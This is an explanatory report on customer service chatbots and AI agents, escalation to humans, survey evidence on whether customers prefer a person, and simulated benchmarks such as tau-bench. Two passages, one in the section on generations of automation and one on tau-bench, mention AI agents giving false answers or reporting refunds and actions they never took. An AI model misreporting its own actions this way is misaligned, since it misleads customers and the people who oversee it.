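# Customer service chatbots and the right to reach a human

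## What happens when a customer contacts a company today?

Automated customer service uses machines to answer people who contact a company with a question, complaint or request. It began with recorded telephone menus and spread to websites and apps through chatbots, which are programs that converse by text or voice. In the last few years companies have added AI agents, which are built on large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT), converse freely and may act on a customer's account. Human agents, the employees and contractors who answer customers for a company, handle much of what the machines don't resolve.

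Some recent laws give customers a right to reach a human, which means a company must connect them to a human agent on request, usually within a set time. California enacted one in September 2026, and companies in Spain have until 28 December 2026 to comply with another.

### One disputed charge, four ways of answering it

Take a customer who finds a charge on a card statement for something that never arrived, and who phones the bank.

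A customer who phones a company reaches an automated menu, known in the trade as interactive voice response (IVR). As Balaji, Mishra and colleagues explain in *Beyond IVR* (2026), IVR uses voice prompts and key presses to gather information and route calls along a fixed decision tree. The menu receives only a digit, a spoken word or two, and perhaps a card number. It can read out a balance or put the caller in a queue. But it probably has no option for "the parcel never came and the shop has stopped replying", so the customer picks the nearest one, such as "report fraud", and waits for what may be the wrong team. That team often receives little more than the chosen option and the digits the caller typed.

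On the bank's website, the same customer might meet a scripted chatbot, which matches requests to a fixed list of topics and gives prepared answers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) distinguishes the simplest chatbots, where customers click through buttons, from those that search typed text for keywords. Other systems use a trained classifier. In a template from *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), the software receives the customer's sentence and picks the best match from 4 to 21 configured "intents" (the industry's term for what a customer wants), or "no intent".

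*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such bot answered questions about a bank's referral bonuses. Classifiers and text patterns selected a branch, which either fetched the customer's records or returned a prewritten answer. A scripted chatbot can therefore look things up, as long as it selects the right branch. A message about a disputed charge may well contain the words "charge", "delivery" and "refund", and if the bot selects the branch for "charge", the customer gets a paragraph about card fees.

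An AI agent works from the whole conversation. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the British bank NatWest built for customers reporting problem payments. Its instructions contain the bank's policies. It asks follow-up questions, sums up the key facts and files the case as fraud (a payment the customer never made), a scam (a payment the customer was tricked into making), a dispute (a disagreement with a shop) or inconclusive. The first three need different specialists. With the best of five language models, the agent sorted cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's older phone menu. In that test, language models played the customers, imitating real callers from old transcripts. When the bank's own experts played the customer, the gain was 16%.

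NatWest's agent sorts the case, but someone else handles the money. The agent that replaced the referral-bonus bot is similarly limited, because the seven tools Stoianov and colleagues gave it can only retrieve information. Some companies let their agents do more. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, had an AI agent that followed standard procedures to reach a solution when Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied it in a field experiment in August 2024 (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026). You can therefore tell from the term "AI agent" how a system converses, but not what the company lets it do.

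Customers reach a human agent last, and a sample chat from Wang and colleagues shows how a person can help. A customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of 598. The AI agent checked the order and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. This matched the record but didn't help the customer. A human worker took over, confirmed the order number, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and sent the missing money. Unlike the AI agent, the worker suspected that the record might be incomplete and had the power to fix the problem.

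### Why a finding about one generation may not hold for the next

These three generations of automation fail in different ways. When a phone menu fails, customers can usually tell because no option fits. A scripted chatbot misfiles the request and then repeats itself. An AI agent rarely fails to reply, and its typical failure is a fluent, false answer or a report of an action it never took. A survey of people annoyed by scripted chatbots in 2019 measured annoyance with misfiling and repetition, so it's weak evidence of how they would feel about an AI agent. Similarly, NatWest's gain over a phone menu doesn't show that the agent sorts cases better than a person would.

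Even systems that share the label "AI agent" can perform very differently. Stoianov and colleagues used a second language model to flag answers that were unsupported, contradicted the evidence or broke a bank's rules for replies. It flagged 68.6% of the text answers from an off-the-shelf model and 8.6% from the same model after training for the job. Balaji and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the software around it. On a score from 0 to 1 for following a company's procedure, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.564 when it received the whole procedure in one long instruction and 0.717 when the software gave it one step at a time. Both results come from test conversations, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the differences matters more than the individual figures.

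Companies also combine older and newer chatbot technology. Between its scripted bot and its AI agent, the bank described by Stoianov and colleagues used a hybrid, in which a language model interpreted the request but the conversation still followed predetermined paths. A customer would have had trouble telling which of the three was replying.

Findings about the quality of a machine's answers probably become outdated fastest. Findings about queues, or about what people do when a company offers no way out of the automated system, should last longer because they depend more on the company's choices than on the technology.

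### What triggers a transfer, and what travels with it

Escalation is the transfer of a customer from an automated system to a human agent, or from one human agent to a more senior one. The simplest trigger is a keyword, such as "agent", that makes the bot connect the customer to a person. Newer systems often require more than a keyword. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a design in which the software keeps a running record of clarifying questions and requests for a person, then applies a fixed policy to the state of the conversation to determine whether a transfer is appropriate, so a single request may not be enough.

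Low confidence can also trigger a transfer to a person, such as when the classifier returns "no intent" or the AI agent has gone several turns without progress. Companies can apply a rule about the topic before the conversation starts. Alibaba's system sorted incoming chats into those fit for the AI agent and those that needed a person throughout, and fewer than one in ten went to the AI agent. Once a chat was under way, one program checked the customer's wording for signs of frustration, and another checked whether the customer had changed the subject to something the AI agent couldn't handle. NatWest's system also checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable.

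The AI agent that Stoianov and colleagues built transfers a customer to a human operator when the customer explicitly asks for one, when the solution requires powers the agent lacks, or when the customer rejects its explanation and the dispute stays open. It handles hard questions itself if it can answer them from its sources. The customer with the disputed charge could therefore reach a human by asking for one or by continuing to disagree.

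Alibaba's experiment gives a rough idea of how often each trigger fires. Wang and colleagues classified 11,069 chats that began with the AI agent:

| How the chat ended | Share of chats |
|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI agent's abilities and transferred the customer | 44.1% |
| A human supervisor stepped in before any alert | 12.3% |
| Software detected frustration or distrust and transferred the customer | 8.6% |
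| The AI agent finished alone | 35.0% |

Nearly two thirds of these chats ended with a human, although Alibaba had picked them as the easy ones. This figure is from August 2024, three months after the company developed the system, and would likely be lower today.

It isn't always clear what counts as a transfer. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, counts a reply as an escalation if it connects the customer to a live person, opens a ticket for a human specialist or promises that a person will be in touch. Giving the customer a phone number or an email address doesn't qualify. That seems right, because a customer given a phone number still has to go through the phone menu.

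Engineers largely agree on what the human agent should receive when a chatbot transfers a customer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on the original request word for word, a summary of what the system has tried, the reason for the transfer, enough saved detail to resume from the same point, and a next step, labelled as a suggestion. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) adds the customer's details and considers the transfer successful if the customer never has to repeat anything. Both describe good design, but they are not evidence that companies follow it.

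### Ended or solved

Companies judge these systems mostly by their containment rate and their resolution rate. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share in which the problem was solved. If the customer with the disputed charge gives up and closes the chat window, the contact counts toward containment but not resolution.

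Containment is easy to count because the company's logs record every transfer. Resolution is usually harder to measure, since only the customer knows for certain whether the problem was fixed. Researchers therefore use repeat contact as a proxy, because a customer who returns about the same issue presumably didn't get it fixed. Stoianov and colleagues report both measures and note that closing a conversation doesn't necessarily resolve the issue. In an eight-day randomised test, replacing the scripted chatbot with the AI agent raised the share of conversations that closed without a human from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. The fall in repeat contact suggests that the agent wasn't simply closing more conversations without solving the problem. However, repeat contact misses customers who gave up, and the rate depends on how long returns are counted.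 At Alibaba, which counted returns within seven days, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue.

Public bodies have the same difficulty. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported an 88% "level of service" on its main phone lines in the 2024 filing season. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, the agency's internal watchdog, objected that the figure includes callers who wanted a person but got an automated response. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, publishes a measure closer to a resolution rate, called "Once and Done", which was about 85% in its report for March 2025.

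### How common it is, and what it costs

Official figures for AI adoption are lower than public discussion suggests. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year to spring 2026, and that 28.2% of those used virtual agents or chatbots. That means about one in twenty businesses used AI in this way, and about one in seven of those with 100 or more employees. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put the share of firms using AI in any business function at 18% around the turn of the year, and customer service was not among the three most common functions.

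These are shares of firms, but a handful of banks, airlines and phone companies handle a very large number of customer contacts. Figures for contacts are rarer. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs Overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that 76.2% of customer interactions with Britain's tax authority went through automated or digital self-service channels, up from 73.2% the year before. Most of the growth in AI agents is too recent for statistics like these to separate it from older kinds of self-service.

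Trade estimates are much higher and deserve more suspicion. The California Assembly committee repeated a figure from the chatbot company ChatMaxima that 80% of companies were using chatbots for customer service in 2025 or planning to, which doesn't show how many were already using them. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, surveyed 321 heads of customer service in October 2025, and 91% reported pressure from their executives to adopt AI. By August 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that service leaders' spending on AI was up 38%, while their overall budgets were up 2%. Gartner's figures are decent evidence of where the money is going, but they can't be used to infer much about how many customers talk to an AI agent.

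Reliable figures for the cost of each contact are even harder to find. Fox News' *Got a question for the IRS?*, an old and undated report, put it at $42 for each call the agency answered, with calls averaging 12.5 minutes. Time is a better guide, because most of the cost of a human contact is the agent's time. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC customer service* (2024), the British tax authority's advisers spent an average of 13 minutes 48 seconds on each call in 2022–23, up from 11 minutes 24 seconds three years earlier. Their calls took 4.7 million hours in total that year. No budget includes the 7 million hours that customers and their representatives spent waiting to speak to them.

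An automated contact takes almost no staff time when it works, but when it fails, it can take more than if a person had answered from the start. Wang and colleagues matched each of Alibaba's AI-agent chats with a similar chat that a human had handled throughout. Chats the AI agent finished alone were 64.6% shorter. Chats that software transferred for technical reasons were 19.1% longer than their human-only matches, and those it transferred because of frustration were 40.8% longer.

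The savings also tend to be smaller than the containment rate implies. In Stoianov and colleagues' test, the share of conversations needing a human fell by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but human agents' time per customer fell by only 30.4%, presumably because the conversations left for them were the longer ones.

### Four demands that people run together

People who ask for "a human" may want any of four things, and a company can grant one while refusing the rest.

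Customers may want to know that they are talking to a machine. One line at the top of the chat is enough to tell them, but it doesn't help a customer resolve a disputed charge.

A customer who contacts a company may want to reach a person. A support ticket that a specialist answers days later meets this demand, and so does a phone line with a two-hour queue.

Reaching a person quickly is a separate demand, and the expensive one, because the company has to keep enough people on shift. In June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) analysed a version of the bill that became California's law. That version set out three distinct duties: disclosure, a conspicuous way to ask for a human agent, and a good-faith effort to connect the customer with one within 15 minutes or book an appointment.

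Customers may also want a person to decide their case, which speed and courtesy don't provide. Alibaba's human workers followed standard procedures, set out as decision trees with set responses for common situations, and its AI agent followed standard procedures too. A customer could reach a friendly human agent in two minutes and still hear the bot's refusal repeated, because the agent has no power to change it. Conversely, a specialist could review a disputed charge overnight, see that the parcel never arrived and refund the money without the customer ever speaking to anyone.

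## Do customers prefer a person to a machine?

Most customers tell pollsters that they would rather deal with a person, and they said much the same about phone menus before AI agents existed. But many also say they would use the machine if they had to wait for a person. Experiments show that the preference depends on the task, the customer's mood and why the customer thinks the company is using a machine. The best-known experiments tested older bots, so the evidence on what causes these preferences is mostly older than the polling.

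### Tracing two figures in California's analysis

California's Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in June 2026 that generative AI chatbots are increasingly common and "everybody hates them". In support, it cited survey figures showing that 70% of Americans find automated phone systems frustrating and that 81% of consumers would wait a minute or more for a person.

The committee took the 70% figure from a trade article by Mitchell (2025), *US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service*, which credits Data for Progress, a progressive American polling organisation. The figure probably comes from a 2025 poll called *Business Practices Impacting Americans' Time*, cited in the endnotes of Groundwork Collaborative's *Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026). According to The New York Times' *The ‘annoyance economy’ is more than just annoying* (2026), that poll surveyed likely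 voters rather than Americans in general.

The claim also changed as people repeated it. In Mitchell's version, people find it "frustrating" to deal with automated phone systems instead of live staff, and CBS News' *New bill aims to protect American call center jobs and consumers* (2025) has nearly the same wording. The National Law Review's version is that people find automated systems more frustrating than human support. Those are different findings, because a caller can be frustrated by a phone menu and still find waiting for a person more frustrating.

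It's also unclear how frustrated the 70% were. Elsewhere in the poll, people could choose answers from "a little frustrating" to "very frustrating", and the percentage depends heavily on which answers are counted. Groundwork Collaborative reports that 56% called surprise fees very frustrating, while 87% called them at least a little frustrating. And the 70% figure is about phone systems, so it's weak support for a remark about generative AI.

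The 81% figure comes from a March 2024 survey of 594 consumers. Ori Faran, the head of a company that sells AI agents, published it in *Forbes* that August. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the demand for people, but the wait times make the figure less impressive. Of the 81%, 16% would wait eleven minutes or more, and 12% would wait more than five minutes but less than eleven. The other 72% would wait only one to five minutes, so most of them wanted a person who was available almost at once.

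Faran's company repeated the survey in October 2024 with 467 people. Callvu's *Massive Opinion Shift* (2025) reports that the share who would try AI immediately rose from 14% to 37%. The committee's analysis, written about 20 months later, includes only the older figure.

There is some reason to doubt the repeat survey too. The 23-point rise is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but opinions rarely change that much in seven months. The share who had ever used an AI assistant for customer service also rose, from 59% to 75%. Some of that increase is real growth, but some may be because the second sample happened to include keener users of technology.

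Both questions were hypothetical. Respondents had to imagine dealing with the machine and the person, and they weren't told whether either would solve a customer's problem.

### How the question shapes the answer

Companies with something to sell paid for many of the recent surveys. Parloa's *1 in 3 Americans would rather switch brands*, PolyAI (2025) and Lorikeet's *Consumer Attitudes Toward AI Customer Support* (2026) all come from companies that sell AI agents. AnswerConnect, whose results appear in BriefGlance's *The Human Comeback*, sells human answering services. ServiceForge's *Keep Service Human* (2025) used the pollster OnePoll, and its title strongly suggests that it was meant to promote human service. Gartner (2024) and Gartner (2026) come from a firm that sells advice to the managers who buy these systems.

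| Survey | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, December 2023 | 5,728 customers | Would prefer that companies didn't use AI in customer service | 64% |
| PolyAI, February 2025 | 1,000 US consumers | Would talk to a voice assistant if it could accurately meet their needs | 71% |
| ServiceForge, October 2025 | 6,000 people | Would rather speak to a person than AI when contacting a local service | 85% |
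| Gartner, February–March 2026 | 3,566 customers | Companies using generative AI must offer a way to reach a person | 87% |
| Lorikeet, April 2026 | 1,083 people in eight countries | Prefer human support | 68% |
| AnswerConnect, spring 2026, in BriefGlance | Customers | Would rather speak to a person than to AI | 85% |
| Parloa, undated | US consumers | Likely to embrace an automated system that resolves their issue nine times in ten | 85% |

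AnswerConnect found that 85% want a person, while 85% in Parloa's survey would welcome a machine. Many of the same people could have given both answers. Someone asked to choose between "a person" and "AI" probably pictures the last bot they dealt with. Parloa asked about a machine that nearly always works, and it's hard to see why many people would refuse that. But few customers believe they are being offered such a machine. In Parloa's survey, only 13.6% completely trusted AI with a complex service request, and 30.4% didn't trust it at all.

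Small changes in a question can affect a survey's results as much as its sponsor does. When ServiceForge asked people to choose between a person and AI for healthcare, 89% chose the person. *Should This Call Be AI or Human?*, a July 2026 survey of 2,003 American consumers by the telephone answering company Answering Service Care, ranked industries by demand for a human answer. Healthcare again came top, but with only 38%, followed by banking with 34%, while retail had 11%. Most people choose a person when they have to pick, but far fewer seem to insist on one, and they seem to insist least in retail.

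Headlines also distort the answers. In ServiceForge's figures, 29% of callers would hang up on an AI, 33% would stay on the line, and 33% weren't sure or said it depended, but ServiceForge announced that one in three would hang up. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reported a Johns Hopkins University poll in which more than 73% of 2,122 American adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person. But the settings it lists are medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, where a mistake can be far more serious than a late parcel.

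The simple preference for a person has also hardly changed as the technology has. *Businesses love phone menus. People hate them* (WTOP, 2019) reported a survey by the research firm Clutch in which 88% preferred a live agent to a phone menu. About the same share now prefer a person to AI, though the questions differ, so this isn't a proper trend. Still, if people answer a question about a modern AI agent the same way as one about a phone menu, the question probably isn't measuring how good they think the machine is.

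In Gartner's 2026 survey, half of the customers said that generative AI made service easier, even though nearly nine in ten thought a way to reach a person was essential. When Gartner asked those unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a human agent if needed. Much of the demand for a person therefore seems to be demand for the option to switch to one. This fits with gatekeeper aversion, the reluctance to start with a first stage of service that may fail and pass the customer on.

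### What happens to the preference when there is a wait

Lorikeet asked people whether they preferred human or AI support, and 68% chose a human, 7% chose AI and the rest had no preference. When it asked whether they would rather wait 15 minutes for a human or get help from AI immediately, the share choosing AI rose to 44%. Since 24 points of that came from people who had previously preferred a human, about the same share, 44%, were still willing to wait.

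Fifteen minutes is the limit in the June version of California's bill. On these figures, customers offered a choice between an AI agent now and a person after a fifteen-minute wait would split evenly. However, the respondents came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take surveys, and they may be more comfortable with machines than most customers are.

Lorikeet's companion article, *Don't stop at 7%*, describes a further question about how long people would wait for a human before switching to AI. The limit was five minutes for 11% and between five and fifteen minutes for another 42%, while 16% would wait as long as it took. The main report presents these answers as the share who "abandon a human queue", although nobody observed people hanging up.

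People's willingness also depends heavily on the task. Lorikeet asked whether they would be fine with AI support in six situations:

| Situation | Fine with AI |
|---|---|
| Resetting a password | 71% |
| Refund on a cancelled order | 53% |
| Checking insurance coverage | 45% |
| Medication side effects | 42% |
| Loan or repayment options | 38% |
| Disputing a charge | 29% |

A password reset has one correct outcome, and the customer can tell at once whether it worked, but a disputed charge requires someone to weigh the customer's account against a record that may be incomplete. Stakes alone don't explain the order, because a bad reaction to medication can be far more serious than a wrong charge. People seem to prefer a person when they expect to have to persuade someone. This fits the most common reason people gave Lorikeet for preferring a human, which was wanting someone who understood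 their situation (40%). Only 8% cited a bad experience with AI.

Reports of what people have done are somewhat better evidence than reports of what they would do. *Consumers Dissatisfied With Interactive Voice Response* (Eddy, 2016) describes a survey of 1,321 Americans. Most started out intending to reach a live agent, and they often worked around the phone menu to get one. In ServiceForge's 2025 survey, 83% of respondents had at some point asked for a real person instead of an AI agent or chatbot.

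But people also go to machines by choice. Gartner found in 2026 that customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as the company's own chatbot in their most recent service interaction. They chose the outside tool even though it can't see their account or issue a refund. One reason may be that the company's chatbot is designed to serve the company's interests.

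### Marking down the machine for being a machine

Experiments can separate customers' dislike of machines from their dislike of bad service by keeping the service the same and changing only whether they believe a person or a machine is providing it.

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from a voice bot or a human worker, and varied whether and when the bot disclosed that it was a bot. Without disclosure, the bot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence hadn't changed. Purchases fell less when disclosure came late and among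 customers who had used AI before.

This result is a poor guide to customer service. The company made the calls, which were highly structured, so the customers hadn't asked for anything and lost little by hanging up. A person with a blocked card has a strong reason to keep talking. But in customer service too, the label alone can change how people treat the same performance.

In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (2023), Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues studied how people reacted to real service bots, from chatbots to humanoid robots, in laboratory and field settings. People rated service lower when a bot provided it than when a person did, even when the service was identical, because they assumed that the company had automated to cut its own costs at customers' expense. When the company shared the savings through a discount, people no longer rated the bot's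 service lower.

That belief was common among the consumers in Callvu's March 2024 survey, 57% of whom chose saving money or eliminating jobs as the top reason companies were bringing in AI assistants. Companies do hope to save on staff. On this account, a discount works because it lets the customer benefit from the machine too.

Language models have improved chatbots' replies, but people still respond less favourably to replies labelled as AI, at least when they want sympathy. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024) that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI. In the nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues asked 6,282 people to describe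 an emotional situation, then gave them an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants rated the replies labelled human as more empathetic and supportive.

So the effect that Luo and colleagues found still appears with much better machines, though it may not be the same size. The newer studies measured ratings of sympathy rather than purchases, and none of their participants were trying to get a refund.

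Choice seems to matter as well as labelling. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that AI support had an advantage only when people had chosen it, though it shifted their preferences even when they hadn't. If the same holds in customer service, customers would respond less well to a company that forces everyone through an AI agent than to one that offers the same agent as an option.

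### Angry customers

In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues studied customer anger using experiments and chat records from an international telecommunications company. They compared bots with more and fewer humanlike features, such as a name, a face and chatty first-person language. Among customers who arrived angry, a more humanlike bot lowered satisfaction, opinion of the company and intention to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry showed no such effect. Customers expect more of a humanlike bot, and angry customers react badly when it falls short.

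This study compares two kinds of bot, so it doesn't test whether angry customers need a human, though people often cite it as showing that they do. It supports the narrower advice not to give a weak bot a friendly face. An AI agent sounds humanlike with or without a face, so it raises expectations by default. But it can also meet more of them, and which effect is larger is an open question.

Alibaba's August 2024 field experiment with an AI agent covered 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Wang and colleagues found that human workers preserved service quality when the software transferred problems the AI agent couldn't handle, but were less effective when it transferred customers who had become frustrated.

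Anger may make customers want a person but also make them harder for that person to satisfy, which would mean the time to offer one is before they lose patience. Alibaba randomised the use of the AI agent but couldn't randomise anger, so another possible explanation is that the customers who got frustrated had the worst problems.

### Embarrassing and sensitive matters

Embarrassment can make customers prefer a chatbot to a person. In *Avoiding Embarrassment Online* (2024), Jin, Walker and Reczek asked 386 students to imagine buying medicine from one of two online drugstores, one with human service agents and one with chatbots. For hay fever medicine, 91% chose the store with human agents, but for diarrhoea medicine, 81% chose the one with chatbots. People see a chatbot as having less of a mind, so they worry less about being judged by it. Giving the chatbot a cartoon human face and emotional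 language reduced this advantage.

These students only imagined making the purchase, and a simple chatbot is particularly unthreatening. Customers might be less comfortable with an AI agent that expresses sympathy and remembers them from an earlier conversation.

Lorikeet's 2026 survey appears to confirm the pattern. When people had something sensitive to share, 21% preferred AI, up from a baseline of 7%. However, 39% preferred a human, and 40% had no preference. Lorikeet's claim that 61% will share sensitive information "with AI over a human" counts the people with no preference as if they preferred AI.

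Lorikeet's sensitive topics were money, health and security, where embarrassment is hard to separate from concern about privacy. Fear of being judged gives a customer a reason to prefer a bot, but fear of a leak may not. Someone who has missed a loan payment may be glad that no stranger hears about it and still worry about where the record goes. Callvu's two surveys show that worry. Between March and October 2024, AI gained ground on nine of the ten qualities that people compared but lost five points on security and privacy.

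### When the machine solves the problem

Castelo and colleagues found that when a bot's service was unambiguously better than a human's, people rated the bot higher. This is the most direct evidence that the preference for a person depends on performance. But customers have to be able to see clearly that the bot did better, which is easy with speed and harder with something like the fairness of a decision.

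Recent surveys fit this, though they are less rigorous. In Lorikeet's survey, 52% of respondents had had a good experience with AI support, and half of those thought better of the company afterwards, while 3% thought worse of it. However, Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reported that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general.

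A Verizon survey of 5,000 consumers in seven countries, reported in Storyboard18's *Human touch trumps AI*, found that 88% were satisfied with service handled mostly or fully by people, and 60% with service driven by AI. Companies choose which customers get which kind of service, so the gap can't be attributed to AI alone. The most common complaint about automated service, cited by 47%, was being unable to reach a live agent when they needed one, so some of the dissatisfaction with AI may come from the lack of that option.

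For routine tasks with a clear result, such as a password reset or a simple refund, customers' preference for a person looks weak, and a machine that works immediately will probably win most of them over. The preference is likely to last longer for disputes and when customers want sympathy, because they partly want a person to have listened. These surveys can't establish how often AI agents solve the problem.

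Some people will want a human agent no matter how good the machine gets. In a Lorikeet survey, 58% of people agreed that they didn't care whether they dealt with AI or a human as long as the problem got solved, but 23% disagreed. Some who disagreed may doubt that AI would solve the problem, and others may feel that being handed to a machine is disrespectful even when it does.

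## Do automated agents solve problems as well as people do?

In the largest field experiment, an AI agent supervised by people handled standard requests, such as those about a missing refund, faster than people alone did. It solved about as many of them, or slightly fewer, but customers rated it lower. That agent dates from 2024. Newer ones do far better in simulated tests, but there is much less evidence of how they do with real customers.

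### What happened at Alibaba

Alibaba randomly assigned workers to two groups. In August 2024, 302 workers supervised the AI agent on standard requests and handled all other requests themselves, while 345 worked without it. The company's software assigned chats to both groups in the same way, so Wang and colleagues could compare the groups on similar chats.

Standard requests took 16.8% less time in the AI group, but customers' average rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within seven days was 2.3 percentage points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

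The margin of error on that last result runs from a slight fall to a rise of about five points, so it doesn't rule out a difference. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis hour by hour instead of day by day, the rise became statistically significant. So the AI agent may well have solved slightly fewer problems than people did.

People didn't set a very high standard, though. They handled about 98% of the chats in the experiment without the AI agent, so the 43% rate of repeat contact mostly reflects their work. Some returning customers were probably only checking on progress, but reaching a person at Alibaba clearly didn't guarantee a solution.

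Compared with their human-only matches, the chats that began with the AI agent did as follows:

| How the chat ended | Change in repeat contact | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Software transferred a problem beyond the AI agent's abilities | No clear change | No clear change |
| A human supervisor stepped in before any alert | Down 3.2 points (borderline) | Down 0.52 |
| Software transferred a frustrated customer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
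| The AI agent finished alone | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The last row is puzzling because these customers returned no more often than those served by a person, yet rated the service almost a point lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the AI agent's style of communication. Some customers may instead have given up, leaving a bad rating and never returning. Only 17% of chats were rated, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

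Frustrated customers did worst on both measures, partly because the workers who took over their chats sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions than workers who took over other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation. These comparisons rest on matching rather than randomisation, so they are less certain than the overall results.

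The AI agent also seems to have helped customers who never dealt with it. Workers in the AI group switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. Across all chats, average time fell by 3.2%, with no measurable change in ratings or repeat contact.

An older field experiment on a phone system had broadly similar results. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of *Voice-based AI in call center customer service* (2023), the voice system reduced complaints in some cases, but when it misheard callers, more of them wanted a person and their outcomes got worse.

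### How easy cases flatter a bot

Only 5.8% of the chats in Alibaba's experiment counted as standard requests, so its results don't show how the AI agent would have handled the other 94.2%. The mix of cases matters even more in company data, because most companies compare the cases their bot handled with those their staff handled, and staff usually get the harder ones.

Suppose a company receives 600 easy requests and 400 hard ones. Its human agents can solve 95% of the easy requests and 60% of the hard ones, while its bot can solve 80% and 20%. The human agents are better at both. But if the company sends every easy request to the bot and every hard one to a person, the bot solves 480 of 600, or 80%, and the human agents solve 240 of 400, or 60%. A manager who compares only those two resolution rates will conclude that the bot is better.

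The distortion can grow as the bot improves. Each time the company moves more fairly easy requests to the bot, the cases left for people get harder, so the human agents' resolution rate falls even if they work as well as before.

Working hours can also distort the comparison, since a bot serves visitors who arrive when human workers are off shift. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares an AI sales agent called Javo with 59 human chat workers on 20 shopping and travel websites. To avoid this distortion, it counts only visitors who arrived while the human workers were on shift. Javo's greeting discloses that it is an AI, because a website's realistic choice is between a disclosed AI and a person.

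The same study shows what a company may mean by "as good as a person". Javo passes if its sales rate is less than 10% below the human workers' rate, after allowing for the margin of error. The reasoning is that a website would accept a modest loss of sales from a much cheaper system. That's sensible for a shop, but a customer with a missing refund wouldn't see a 10% lower chance of getting it back as a modest loss.

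### Simulated customers and real databases

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to give every system the same cases. The best-known tests of this kind are the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family from Sierra, a company that sells AI service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version.

In each task, a language model plays a customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants, and converses with the AI agent being tested. The agent is given the company's policy and tools for looking things up and changing a database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which describes 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the agent passes a task if the database ends up exactly as correct handling would have left it and the agent's replies include all the information the task required.

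This catches agents that report a refund they never issued. But "correct" means correct under the company's policy, so an agent fails if it makes an exception for a simulated customer who demands a refund the policy forbids.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added a harder set of banking tasks. The agent has to search 698 internal documents, some of which mention tools not listed anywhere else. In one example, similar to the disputed card charge at the start, the agent may have to find the right dispute policy across several documents, work out whether the customer should get a provisional credit, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue the credit, in the correct order.

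Sierra's *τ-voice* describes a version of the test for phone calls. Software generates the caller's words, turns them into speech with one of several accents, adds background noise and reduces the sound to phone-line quality. The simulated caller can also interrupt. The most common bottleneck was verifying the caller's identity, because if the agent mishears a name or an email address, every later step fails.

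The weakest part of these tests is the simulated customer. *Lost in Simulation* argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for real users, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) collected ratings of the same kind of service from people and simulated users to measure the gap between them. NatWest's triage agent lost about half of its measured advantage over the phone menu when the bank's experts played the customer instead of language models. A real customer may leave out the key fact, describe two problems at once or get the date wrong.

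Some of the early tasks were also faulty, so some answers counted as failures were probably correct. Sierra has corrected tasks whose expected actions were wrong or ambiguous, many after an audit by Amazon. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, uses a cleaned set of the airline tasks for its main results.

### Ninety percent, eight times over

An AI agent can handle a request correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task repeatedly and reported pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task.

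Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding every time is 81% over two attempts (0.9 × 0.9), about 66% over four, and about 43% over eight. If eight customers bring this agent the same problem, there is about a 57% chance that at least one of them gets the wrong result. To have a 90% chance of succeeding all eight times, the agent would need a success rate of about 98.7% on each attempt.

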